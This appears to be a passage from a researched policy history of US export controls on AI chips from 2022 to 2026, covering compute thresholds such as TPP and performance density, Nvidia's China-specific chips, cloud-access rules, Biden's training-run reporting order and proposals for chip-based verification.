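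Estevez also said that nobody had ever asked him to balance the controls against trade, and that Raimondo's guidance was to protect national security. His statements seem to conflict with the anonymous accounts of a reluctant department. But he was speaking in public three weeks after the rule came out, and was unlikely to describe a disagreement with his own secretary. The two versions are more consistent if Raimondo accepted the controls but wanted them to be less restrictive.

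The best evidence of that comes from the following year, when officials were debating the 2023 revision. Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to one the revision would ban, one person told The Wire China. The White House and the other three departments rejected the idea. But Raimondo favoured other parts of the revision and pressed allied governments hard to match the American rules. In December 2024 she said publicly that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand".

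Companies objected as well. An NSC official described Nvidia's lobbying as a scorched-earth campaign, but Estevez said in October 2022 that no company had told him the rule would ruin its business. Chivvis and Hsia conclude that the lobbying and the dispute among departments slowed the decision and made the first version more cautious. Even with former researchers in the White House, more than a year passed between the approval of their strategy paper and the rule.

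### Sullivan's speech and the October decision

Biden had signed off on the controls by early 2022, according to The Wire China, but his officials were still negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands that summer. On 2 August House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded with large military exercises around the island. On 26 August the administration privately told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. CSIS dates the first public disclosure to 1 September. For the next five weeks, outsiders could see only part of the policy, and many criticized it.

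One former official said that the exercises around Taiwan "enabled us to pull the trigger". Another said that they had made the controls more urgent but that the work was already well under way. Estevez said publicly that the timing "just worked out" because a very complex rule was ready. All three accounts are consistent with the crisis affecting the date of a policy the president had already decided on.

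In a speech in Washington on 16 September, Sullivan said that the United States' earlier goal of staying "a couple of generations ahead" of China in certain technologies was no longer enough. "We must maintain as large of a lead as possible," he said.

Under the old standard, which officials called "n-2", China could have chips two generations behind the newest. This made sense when the danger was a single advanced chip inside a missile or a radar. It makes less sense for AI, because a company can connect thousands of older chips to train one model. Suppose each generation is two and a half times as fast as the last. A company limited to chips two generations old would need a little over six of them to do the work of one new chip. It would pay more for hardware and electricity and have a harder time connecting the chips, but a company with government support might accept that. It could then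 train as large a model as its American rivals. One former White House official gave essentially this reason for dropping the standard.

The speech made public a change that was already in the plan. Under the old goal, the United States could sell China increasingly advanced chips as long as its own chips kept improving too. Under the new goal, any improvement in China's chips was a setback. In October, Estevez was asked whether the limit would rise as technology advanced, and he said he expected it to stay the same. With a fixed limit, the gap between the chips that American and Chinese companies can buy grows with each new generation.

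Even three weeks after the rule came out, however, its two most prominent defenders, Sullivan and Estevez, described its goal a little differently. Estevez said that the United States was no longer trying to stay two generations ahead and was "now just trying to keep ahead". Sullivan's version also differed from the advice that came with CSET's founding grant, whose funder had warned officials against confusing superiority with security.

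### How Japan and the Netherlands joined

The 2020 papers had treated allied cooperation as essential, since a Chinese factory that could not buy an American machine might buy a Japanese one. The administration decided not to wait for the allies. Estevez said that the United States was willing to go alone "as a down payment", to show its allies that it was prepared to accept costs too. He thought this was safe for a while because the roughly 11 American tools on the list had no foreign competitors yet. ASML or Tokyo Electron, a large Japanese toolmaker, could eventually develop substitutes.

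Talks sped up after the October controls. In January 2023 Sullivan met his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately at Blair House, the government's guest house. He gave them three arrows stitched together on white fabric, a reference to a Japanese parable about strength in numbers. By the end of the month both governments had agreed to follow the American lead.

The three countries differed over which companies and tools to restrict and whether their citizens could service machines already in China, and the American rules were stricter on each point. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan mainly wanted to keep China from using AI for military purposes, but he also thought Japan was obviously following the United States. In his view, the Japanese government could accept the lost sales but not a conflict with the United States.

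The agreement gave Khan and Flynn much of the equipment coalition they had asked for. They had suggested joint research programmes to compensate the toolmakers for lost sales. The United States instead acted first and then used its influence over two allies that depended on it for defence.

### What the officials say moved them

The most ambitious motive in the accounts is winning a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says Biden officials believed restrictions on technology would be essential to winning it. This claim is less well documented than it appears, because its footnote cites an explanation of AGI by the consulting firm McKinsey and no interview. The nearby claims about scaling come from a single former White House official. The account is still plausible, since the NSC team had informal contacts with leading AI companies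 and a belief in scaling would naturally lead to an interest in AGI. But the interviews took place in 2025, when AGI was discussed far more in Washington than in 2021, and people may have described their earlier thinking in later terms.

Officials at the time gave more conventional motives. Estevez said in October 2022 that the best chips could improve sensors, precision-guided weapons and aircraft that evade radar, and that China already used AI to suppress its own population. He did not mention AGI. An anonymous official recalled Pentagon worries that the Chinese armed forces would catch up. In their paper from before Khan took office, Khan and Flynn had mentioned hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight.

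Sullivan told The Wire China in 2025 that frontier AI would give its owners strategic, military and intelligence advantages that the United States should never surrender. He was also defending his own policy, since the Trump administration was loosening the controls at the time. Chhabra told Chivvis and Hsia that the United States was finally pushing back in a technology war that China had waged for decades. In *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, an interview with the China newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, he focused on how long the United States and its allies could keep their lead in chipmaking before China could do without them.

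Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, rejects the military explanation. He called it "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and said the real aim was economic competition. Ball had no part in the 2022 decision. Estevez denied an economic motive at the time, but he conceded that the controls would affect a small part of China's economy and said national security would outweigh this.

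The design of the October controls is consistent with two different motives. The controls covered Chinese internet companies as well as the armed forces and their suppliers, as one would expect if officials feared any very large concentration of AI chips, whoever owned it. A government worried only about missiles and radar might have let the internet companies buy what they liked. But Estevez also pointed to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of sharing technology between companies and the armed forces. An official who thought that civilian chips would end up in military hands would have written the same rule.

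## How computing power became a legal threshold for chip exports

The White House officials who planned the October 2022 controls wanted to keep the best AI chips out of China, but chip sellers need to know exactly which chips require a licence. BIS therefore based the policy on a numerical threshold. The United States had regulated computers with such thresholds since the early 1990s, with advice from outside experts, and had found it hard to keep any threshold in place for long.

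### CoCom and the Bucy report

From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Its members met in Paris to negotiate lists of banned goods, which came to include computers, software, telecommunications systems and metalworking machines. CoCom was not based on a treaty because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade.

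In 1976 a Pentagon advisory panel of industry and defence experts, led by J. Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, argued that the lists concentrated on the wrong things. It wanted controls on the know-how needed to design and manufacture a product. "Technology is not science and it is not products," the panel wrote. A Soviet ministry that bought an American computer gained only that machine, but if its engineers learned how to make computers, it could build more.

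*Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article on what CoCom's history implies for the controls on China, describes how this advice broadened the Cold War controls. The Defense Department drew up a list of critical technologies in fifteen areas, from sensors to underwater systems. The same know-how often served civilian and military products, so it became harder to tell which trade was harmless. The Bucy panel thought that even computers for ordinary commercial use should be controlled, because they would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology.

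It is unclear how much these controls achieved. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. He was judging his own programme, and the CIA soon revealed that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives more weight to the Soviet economy's failure to absorb the technology it did obtain. Chinese companies are much better at absorbing foreign technology, so the same controls might achieve less against them.

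Bucy's reasoning reappears in the part of the October 2022 controls that restricts advanced Chinese factories' access to chipmaking tools and help from American engineers. The limit on AI chips is a product control of the kind his panel wanted to de-emphasize, and it comes from a different set of rules.

### Supercomputer limits in the 1990s

A list can name a machine tool and stay accurate for years, but a list of fast computers goes out of date almost at once. In the early 1990s the United States and its allies began to use a formula instead. For each processor, an exporter calculated

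theoretical performance = R × (1/3 + W ÷ 96),

where R is the number of operations per second, in millions, and W is the length in bits of the numbers processed. Longer numbers are more precise and take more work, so a 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. The exporter then combined the processors' scores into a total in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS.

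The formula did not specify where to set the limit. In 1995 Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart proposed a way to choose one in a study for the Commerce and Defense departments, written at Stanford University's arms-control centre. They looked for two levels of computing power. The lower was the power of the best computer that a government could not realistically keep from foreign buyers, because companies had sold so many of them or because they were small, cheap and easy to resell or upgrade. The upper was the least power that important military work required, such as designing weapons or aircraft. A sensible limit would lie between the two, and there would be no point in having one if the lower level ever passed the upper.

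The study that the Clinton administration relied on for its 1996 export rules put the lower limit for a workable threshold at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) in mid-1995 and projected that it would reach about 7,000 by 1997. Many of the military applications it identified needed around 7,000 MTOPS, or 10,000 and more. From January 1996, the administration required licences to sell computers above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia, and computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers there. In 1998 the US General Accounting Office (GAO) criticized the study for providing little empirical evidence that such computers were uncontrollable and for not assessing what the countries of concern could do with them.

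The limit for these countries rose to 28,000 MTOPS in 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002. It grew 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months, because it followed the lower of Goodman's two levels, which rose with every new generation of mass-market processors. A weapons calculation that needed 10,000 MTOPS in 1995 still needed 10,000 in 2002, but by then offices all over the world had machines that could do it. Buyers could also link many cheap computers into a powerful one, and in December 2000 the GAO judged the whole system ineffective.

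A fixed limit can therefore last only if the target country cannot buy faster machines elsewhere or make its own. Estevez expected the October 2022 limit to stay where it was, which would be possible only if the controls on chipmaking tools also worked.

Officials also needed a new unit for measuring computing power. In 2006 BIS had replaced MTOPS with a measure that counted only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. This suited scientific supercomputers, but training an AI model needs much less precision. The A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second but fewer than 20 trillion 64-bit ones, so the old measure left out most of the computing power that made it valuable.

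### October 2022: speed and connections

The October 2022 rule set two conditions, and a chip needed a licence for China only if it met both. In the text that BIS published, they are

bit length × TOPS ≥ 4,800, and
transfer rate to and from other chips ≥ 600 gigabytes per second,

where TOPS means trillions of operations per second. The bit length is in the formula because a chip can usually do twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The A100 does 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 624 trillion at 8 bits, and both give a score of 4,992. Without this adjustment, the result would depend on which figure the seller chose to report.

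BIS told exporters to use the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in its manual or brochure. A company could therefore classify a chip without testing it, and two companies would get the same answer. But that speed is a theoretical maximum, well above what real training runs achieve.

The A100's score was only 4 per cent above the limit, and its links to other chips ran at exactly the limit of 600 gigabytes per second. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. Officials seem to have started from the chip they wanted to restrict and set the limits to cover it, whereas Goodman and his colleagues had started from what a military task required. Nobody had shown that it was safe for China to have a chip scoring 4,700 but not one scoring 4,900.

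The condition on transfer rates reflected an insight from AI research that a chip with slow links is less useful in a large training run, however fast its arithmetic. A separate part of the rule restricted many items destined for supercomputers in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system that could perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second, within 41,600 cubic feet.

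But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by weakening either one. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but had slower links, at 400 gigabytes per second. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. Both chips complied with the rule as written. The slower links were inconvenient, but good engineers could arrange the work so that the chips communicated less, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 on H800s.

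BIS justified the rule by citing military planning, the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and surveillance. The rule did not address AI accidents or the training of dangerous models by American companies. It also did not limit how many weaker chips a Chinese company could buy or stop the company from renting A100s in another country.

### October 2023: performance density

A year later BIS rewrote the chip limit, after consulting extensively with its technical advisory committees, through which industry specialists advise the government. As in Bucy's time, people from the industry helped to decide what it could sell. The condition on transfer rates disappeared, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences. The new measure of speed was total processing performance:

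TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second a chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third, which is the basic step in training a model. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, which is why the TPP formula includes a 2. For the chips discussed here, TPP gives the same scores as the 2022 formula.

The second measure was performance density:

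performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres.

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and only dies with modern three-dimensional transistors count towards the area. BIS added this measure because manufacturers could get around a limit on each chip's speed by selling smaller chips. If a manufacturer cut the A100's design into three equal parts, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, and a buyer could mount three of them side by side to get the equivalent of an A100. But each part would do as much work per square millimetre as the original, so a limit on density would still cover it.

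For chips meant for data centres, the rule created two categories. The stricter one covered any chip with

- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

The milder category covered chips below those levels that had

- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

An exporter could notify BIS before sending chips in the less strictly controlled category to China, and BIS then decided whether to require a licence. Chips outside both categories needed no licence under this part of the rules unless the buyer or the intended use was restricted.

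The table applies both years' tests to five Nvidia chips, using the company's published specifications and reported figures for the H20.

| Chip | TPP | Links, gigabytes per second | October 2022 test | Performance density | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | 6.0 | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not restricted | 6.0 | Restricted |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Restricted | 19.4 | Restricted |
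| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Not restricted | 19.4 | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not restricted | 2.9 | Not restricted |

Nvidia made the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the 2,400 limit. Its die is as large as the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. At the same speed, a die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have exceeded that limit. The density rule therefore pushed Nvidia towards selling a large, expensive chip with much of its arithmetic capacity switched off.

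The 2023 rule also covered many more countries, to make it harder for Chinese buyers to get chips through intermediaries. BIS said it would presumptively approve licences for most of the added destinations, but presumptively deny them to any company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the chips were going. A data centre in Malaysia could buy H100s if a Malaysian company owned it, but probably not if a Chinese company did.

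BIS had received 43 comments on the first version. One commenter complained that only a small group of experts could understand it. BIS disagreed but still simplified the entry for chips. The new test is harder to evade than the old one, but it has six thresholds instead of two, so it may not be much easier to follow.

### Memory and the H20

TPP measures arithmetic, but a chip also has to fetch the numbers it works on from memory. To produce each word or piece of a word, the chip has to read essentially all the parameters the language model is using. An H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can go through a model with 70 billion parameters that occupies 70 gigabytes about 48 times a second. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it can go through the same model about 57 times. For a single user, the H20, which BIS allowed, could therefore answer faster than the banned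 H100, even though the H100 had almost seven times the TPP. The H100 is faster when it serves many users at once or trains a model, because it then does more arithmetic each time it reads a parameter.

Thresholds based on arithmetic therefore captured less of what made a chip useful as inference grew.

In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. It used another density measure, a stack's speed in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres, and set the limit at 2. A common type of stack delivered 819 gigabytes per second from about 120 square millimetres, a density of nearly 7. BIS noted that every stack then in production exceeded the limit, so the rule in effect banned the whole product.

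The memory rule targeted Chinese chip designers such as Huawei, which depended on foreign suppliers for memory stacks. It followed the same reasoning as CSET's work on the supply chain, because only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron, led the market. But the limit did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could still sell the H20 with its fast memory.

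In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the bandwidth of its connections to other chips, or a combination of the two. The government was now restricting chips by both of the features that TPP left out, but through a letter to one company rather than a new threshold in the published rules. In July Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant the licences. The rule that defined TPP was still unchanged in August, when Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales.

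### The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

Earlier thresholds applied to individual chips, though what an AI developer can do depends on how many it has. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, one of the Biden administration's last measures, limited the total quantity of chips. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted certain safety and security measures.

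The rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could obtain chips with few restrictions, while China and other embargoed countries could expect refusals. Most other countries fell in between, and each had a basic quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the quota equalled about 50,000 H100s. Smaller buyers could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without using up their country's quota. Companies that met security standards could qualify for more.

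As Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes, the rule also added controls on the weights, or trained parameters, of some models whose developers had not published them. These weights required a licence if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. A country that put its whole quota of 50,000 H100s into one cluster, running at 40 per cent of maximum speed, would need about two months to train a model at that threshold. The quota would have let most countries train some models at this threshold, but not many.

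This rule borrowed more from the theory of compute governance than any other chip rule from 2022 to 2026. It used chips to control how much AI development happened where, offered access in return for conditions, and treated the total computation used in training as a sign of a model's capability. But the conditions mainly aimed to prevent theft and diversion. A company that trained a dangerous model inside the United States would not have broken the rule, no matter how much computation it used.

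The rule never came into use. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it (summarized in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). The same day, BIS warned that using certain Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend, risked violating American export controls.

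BIS did not publish a formal repeal for another 18 months, which caused a legal problem. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 requirement on companies with Chinese headquarters to a different part of the regulations. Once BIS stopped enforcing the rule, lawyers were unsure whether the older requirement inside it still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did. Quartz (2026) linked the question to whether Chinese AI companies had been able to get advanced chips through their operations in countries such as Malaysia.

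### January 2026: selling the H200

In January 2026 BIS switched from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for applications to sell China chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so the new limits are just above its specifications, much as the 2022 limits were just below those of the A100. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, exceeds both limits.

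Memory bandwidth was now part of the public test. The rule also brought back a limit on quantity, under which a seller could ship to China no more than half as much of a product as it had shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter had to certify that the sales would not delay American customers' orders or take up factory capacity needed to fill them. These conditions treat chips as scarce and are meant to guarantee the United States a larger share. They are closer to Sullivan's aim of keeping a lead than to the older idea that some level of computing power is too dangerous to sell.

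The cap applied to each product separately, so it did not limit China's total supply. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cited an estimate that Chinese buyers could obtain just under a million H200s, more than twice as many comparable chips as Chinese factories were expected to make that year. A million H200s have about the same total TPP as almost seven million H20s.

An independent American laboratory had to test a sample of each shipment before it left the United States. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, so they had to pass through the United States on the way to China, which also allowed the American government to collect a 25 per cent tariff. The laboratory could confirm how fast a chip was, but not who would use it. Tang and Tran pointed out that buyers in China could redirect the chips after delivery or hide behind shell companies, and that American officials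 had little means of checking there.

Tang and Tran also thought the government had never decided whether it wanted to cap China's capability, slow its progress or influence how it developed. If the aim was to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, as the Treasury had argued in 2022, Beijing could undermine it. Chinese officials were reportedly approving some imports only if the buyer also bought a minimum share of Chinese chips. They expected the H200s to ease China's shortage for a while without creating lasting dependence.

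The rise from 4,800 to 21,000 had a different cause from the increases of the 1990s. Officials raised the supercomputer limits then because they had concluded that they could no longer stop the sales. In January 2026, China's own factories could not supply enough chips to replace the H200, so the United States could still choose whether to allow sales. It kept the licence requirement but decided to grant some licences.

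### November 2026: renting chips abroad

A company that rented time on a chip did not import anything, so the licence requirements for chips did not apply to it directly. Tang and Tran called cloud services the path of least resistance for buyers who could not import the chips. The House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend export control authority to cloud services.

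In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security used its existing powers to regulate the chips that a data centre receives. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters of advanced AI chips to obtain a licence if they know that an overseas data centre will use the chips to give Chinese companies a "significant" volume of computing power. A data centre that later starts doing this with chips it already has also needs a licence. Data centres that were doing it before the rule took effect have 90 days to obtain one.

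Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined 12 million TPP, at one data centre or across several linked ones. That is about 760 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, these chips could train a model like GPT-3 in 12 days and one like DeepSeek's V3 in about four months. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take them more than ten years. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough computing power for most ordinary business and research, but would need a licensed provider to train a leading model.

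Customers can try to avoid such a threshold by renting smaller amounts of computing power in many places. Before the rule came out, Tang and Tran reported that several specialists thought the threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch a sensitive job that could be split among ten clusters. The provision on linked data centres partly addresses this, because the sites in a large training run have to exchange results. It does much less about inference, where ten unconnected data centres can each answer a tenth of the questions. To detect that, providers would have to compare information about their customers, including many who had done nothing wrong.

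The rule added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw a high risk of diversion. American companies with data centres there are exempt if the exporter files reports. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the end of loopholes that he said China had exploited for years. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) described the rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive.

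*Hard Then, Harder Now* predicted that the controls would spread, as CoCom's did, however selective they were at first. This was half right, because since 2022 the controls have spread from China to dozens of other countries and from chips to memory and rented computing, but the fastest chip a Chinese company can hope to buy has become much faster.

The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, which was the only chip-era export control that depended on how much computation had gone into a model. BIS cited weapons development, cyberattacks, disinformation and the theft of algorithms as reasons for the new restrictions. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" for AI throughout, because an executive order had changed the name, but contains no test for whether a model is superintelligent or safe.

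The new licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers them a smaller threat to national security. But a recommender can run on the same chips as a language model, and the chips' total processing performance (TPP) is the same either way. So to apply the exemption, a data centre has to find out what its Chinese customers are using the chips for.

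## Two later proposals: training reports and chip location checks

Two other proposals depended on finding out what people do with their chips, and their purpose was closer to AI safety. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs. Around the same time, researchers were designing chips that could prove how their owners had used them. Both ideas had supporters in or near the network behind the export controls, and both could have applied to American developers. They help show whether think tanks could influence government policy on safety as well as they had on security.

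### The duty to report

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Under section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register (2023), any company that was developing a sufficiently powerful model, or intended to, had to tell the Commerce Department about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that work from attackers;
- who held the model's weights and how they guarded them;
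- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and what the company did in response.

Companies had to report any tests of whether the model made it easier to develop biological weapons, exploit software flaws or manipulate events, and whether it might copy itself. The worry about self-copying comes directly from AI safety research, and BIS had not mentioned it in its reasons for the chip controls.

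Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. There are 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds in 100 days, so at 40 per cent of an H100's maximum speed, a run of that size would take

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips.

That is about 300 times the computation used to train GPT-3 and five times the estimate for GPT-4, so the order targeted models that did not exist yet. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, and 29 H100s could reach it in the same 100 days.

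Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total processing power. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s (half as many if the owner counted less precise 8-bit operations). The 29,000 chips in the example fall well below that, so their owner would not have had to report the cluster, but the developer would still have had to report the model.

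Biden's executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War. A president can direct federal agencies but needs authority from Congress to impose new duties on private companies, and Congress had passed no law on reporting AI training. The act is best known for letting the government put its own orders ahead of other customers', but Biden relied on a different provision, which lets the government demand information from industries that matter to national defence.

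That choice limited what the order could do. The order's stated aim was the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for defence. Under section 4.2, Commerce could collect information but could not delay or stop a training run. In January 2024 the White House announced that companies had to start reporting. That September, BIS proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

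### RAND's six recommendations

Six weeks before Biden signed the order, Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, recommended that the government:

1. require owners of large clusters, such as those with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, to report them, secure them and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation;
2. require developers of powerful models to protect them from theft, perhaps starting at 10²⁶ operations;
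3. have independent assessors review these models before, during and after training, and hold back any that were not safe enough;
4. let companies and agencies share safety problems without legal risk;
5. require companies that sell synthetic genes, or machines that make them, to check who their customers are;
6. require screening of synthetic genetic material for possible pathogens.

Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had worked at IARPA, at the White House science office and on the NSC staff. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, was CSET's founding director and had worked at the same three places, according to his Senate testimony *Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

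*Politico* reported in December 2023 that RAND had given the White House substantial written drafts, mainly for section 4. Senator Ted Cruz, who accused RAND of improper influence, gave the same account in a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). According to the letter, Matheny had openly acknowledged that RAND helped with the drafting, but a RAND spokesperson later described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quoted RAND's more general defence that its job is to research important topics and share the results.

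Cruz wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. It covered roughly the same topics but was much weaker on several of them. Its threshold for clusters, measured in H100s, was about ten times higher than Alstott's. Companies had to describe their security, but section 4.2 set no minimum standard for it. The order weakened the recommendation on independent assessment most, because companies could test their own models and nobody could hold one back. Section 4.2 also gave no legal protection to companies that disclosed safety problems. On synthetic genes, the order relied mostly on conditions attached to federal research money.

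The shared figure of 10²⁶ suggests a close connection between RAND and the White House, but it does not show who proposed the number. A draft of the order probably existed by September, so Alstott may have been recommending what he knew the White House already planned.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

Banks must verify who their customers are and report suspicious ones, a practice known as "know your customer". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, October 2023) proposed similar rules for companies that rent out computing power. Microsoft had already suggested something similar. Lennart Heim was also a main author of the 2024 paper on compute governance.

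Cloud companies would check the identity of any customer whose total computation passed a threshold, keep records, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile. Computation would be easy to measure because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100 chip-hours at 40 per cent of maximum speed. A customer could split the work among several providers, so those providers would also need to cooperate.

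Egan and Heim argued that the proposal would close a gap in the export controls, since Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. They said it would also show the government who was training the most capable models anywhere, including in the United States, and let it check whether AI companies kept their safety promises. They opposed a complete ban on renting to Chinese customers because a cloud company can see how much computing power a customer uses and cut it off at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip.

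The identity and reporting rules that Biden asked Commerce to propose for cloud companies would apply only to foreign customers. American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models, and would make sure that their foreign resellers checked customers' identities. The order also used a different legal basis for these rules, citing an existing national emergency over foreign cyberattacks and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate transactions with foreigners during such an emergency.

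Under the interim definition of a large model, a cloud company would have to report a training run only if the run exceeded 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. A foreign customer could therefore have rented 29,000 H100s for a little over 100 days and passed 10²⁶ operations without triggering a report.

### Revocation and the thresholds that remain

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (U.S. Code, notes to *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). A further order told officials to review everything the government had done under it (Federal Register, 2025). Two RAND researchers had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn Biden's order, and urged Congress to consider legislation.

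The duty to report ended just as companies were reaching the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took several times 10²⁶ operations. It was one of the first models known to have passed the threshold.

The European Union and California still use training thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which 2,900 H100s could perform in 100 days. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to determine which developers it covers, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. The largest of these developers must publish their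 plans for managing catastrophic risks, but none of them has to tell the government before starting a large run.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) suggested supplementing chip controls with training thresholds, limits on how people use finished models and checks on cloud customers. But algorithmic progress weakens fixed training thresholds as well as chip controls, so governments would have to keep revising the thresholds.

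By May 2026 Trump was reportedly considering a new order on AI, and Fortune's *Trump’s AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era* (2026) described his advisers as close to adopting many of the policies they had criticized. The argument for some federal oversight of AI developers therefore still had support after Biden's order and its reporting requirement had ended.

### Chips that can prove what they did

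A duty to report works only if companies tell the truth. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed a way to check their reports in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a paper named after a language model from Google's AI company DeepMind. Shavit wanted to let governments enforce rules on large training runs at home, and let rival countries verify each other's compliance with a future agreement without learning each other's secrets.

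The scheme has three parts:

- Each AI chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the weights. Nobody can work backwards from it to the weights, and it is practically impossible to find other weights that give the same number.
- The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model at various stages. An inspector reads the fingerprints from a sample of chips and asks the developer to account for them. To check the record, the inspector repeats short stretches of the training and sees whether they lead from one saved copy to the next.
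- Governments keep track of who owns AI chips, so that nobody can build a large cluster that inspectors don't know about.

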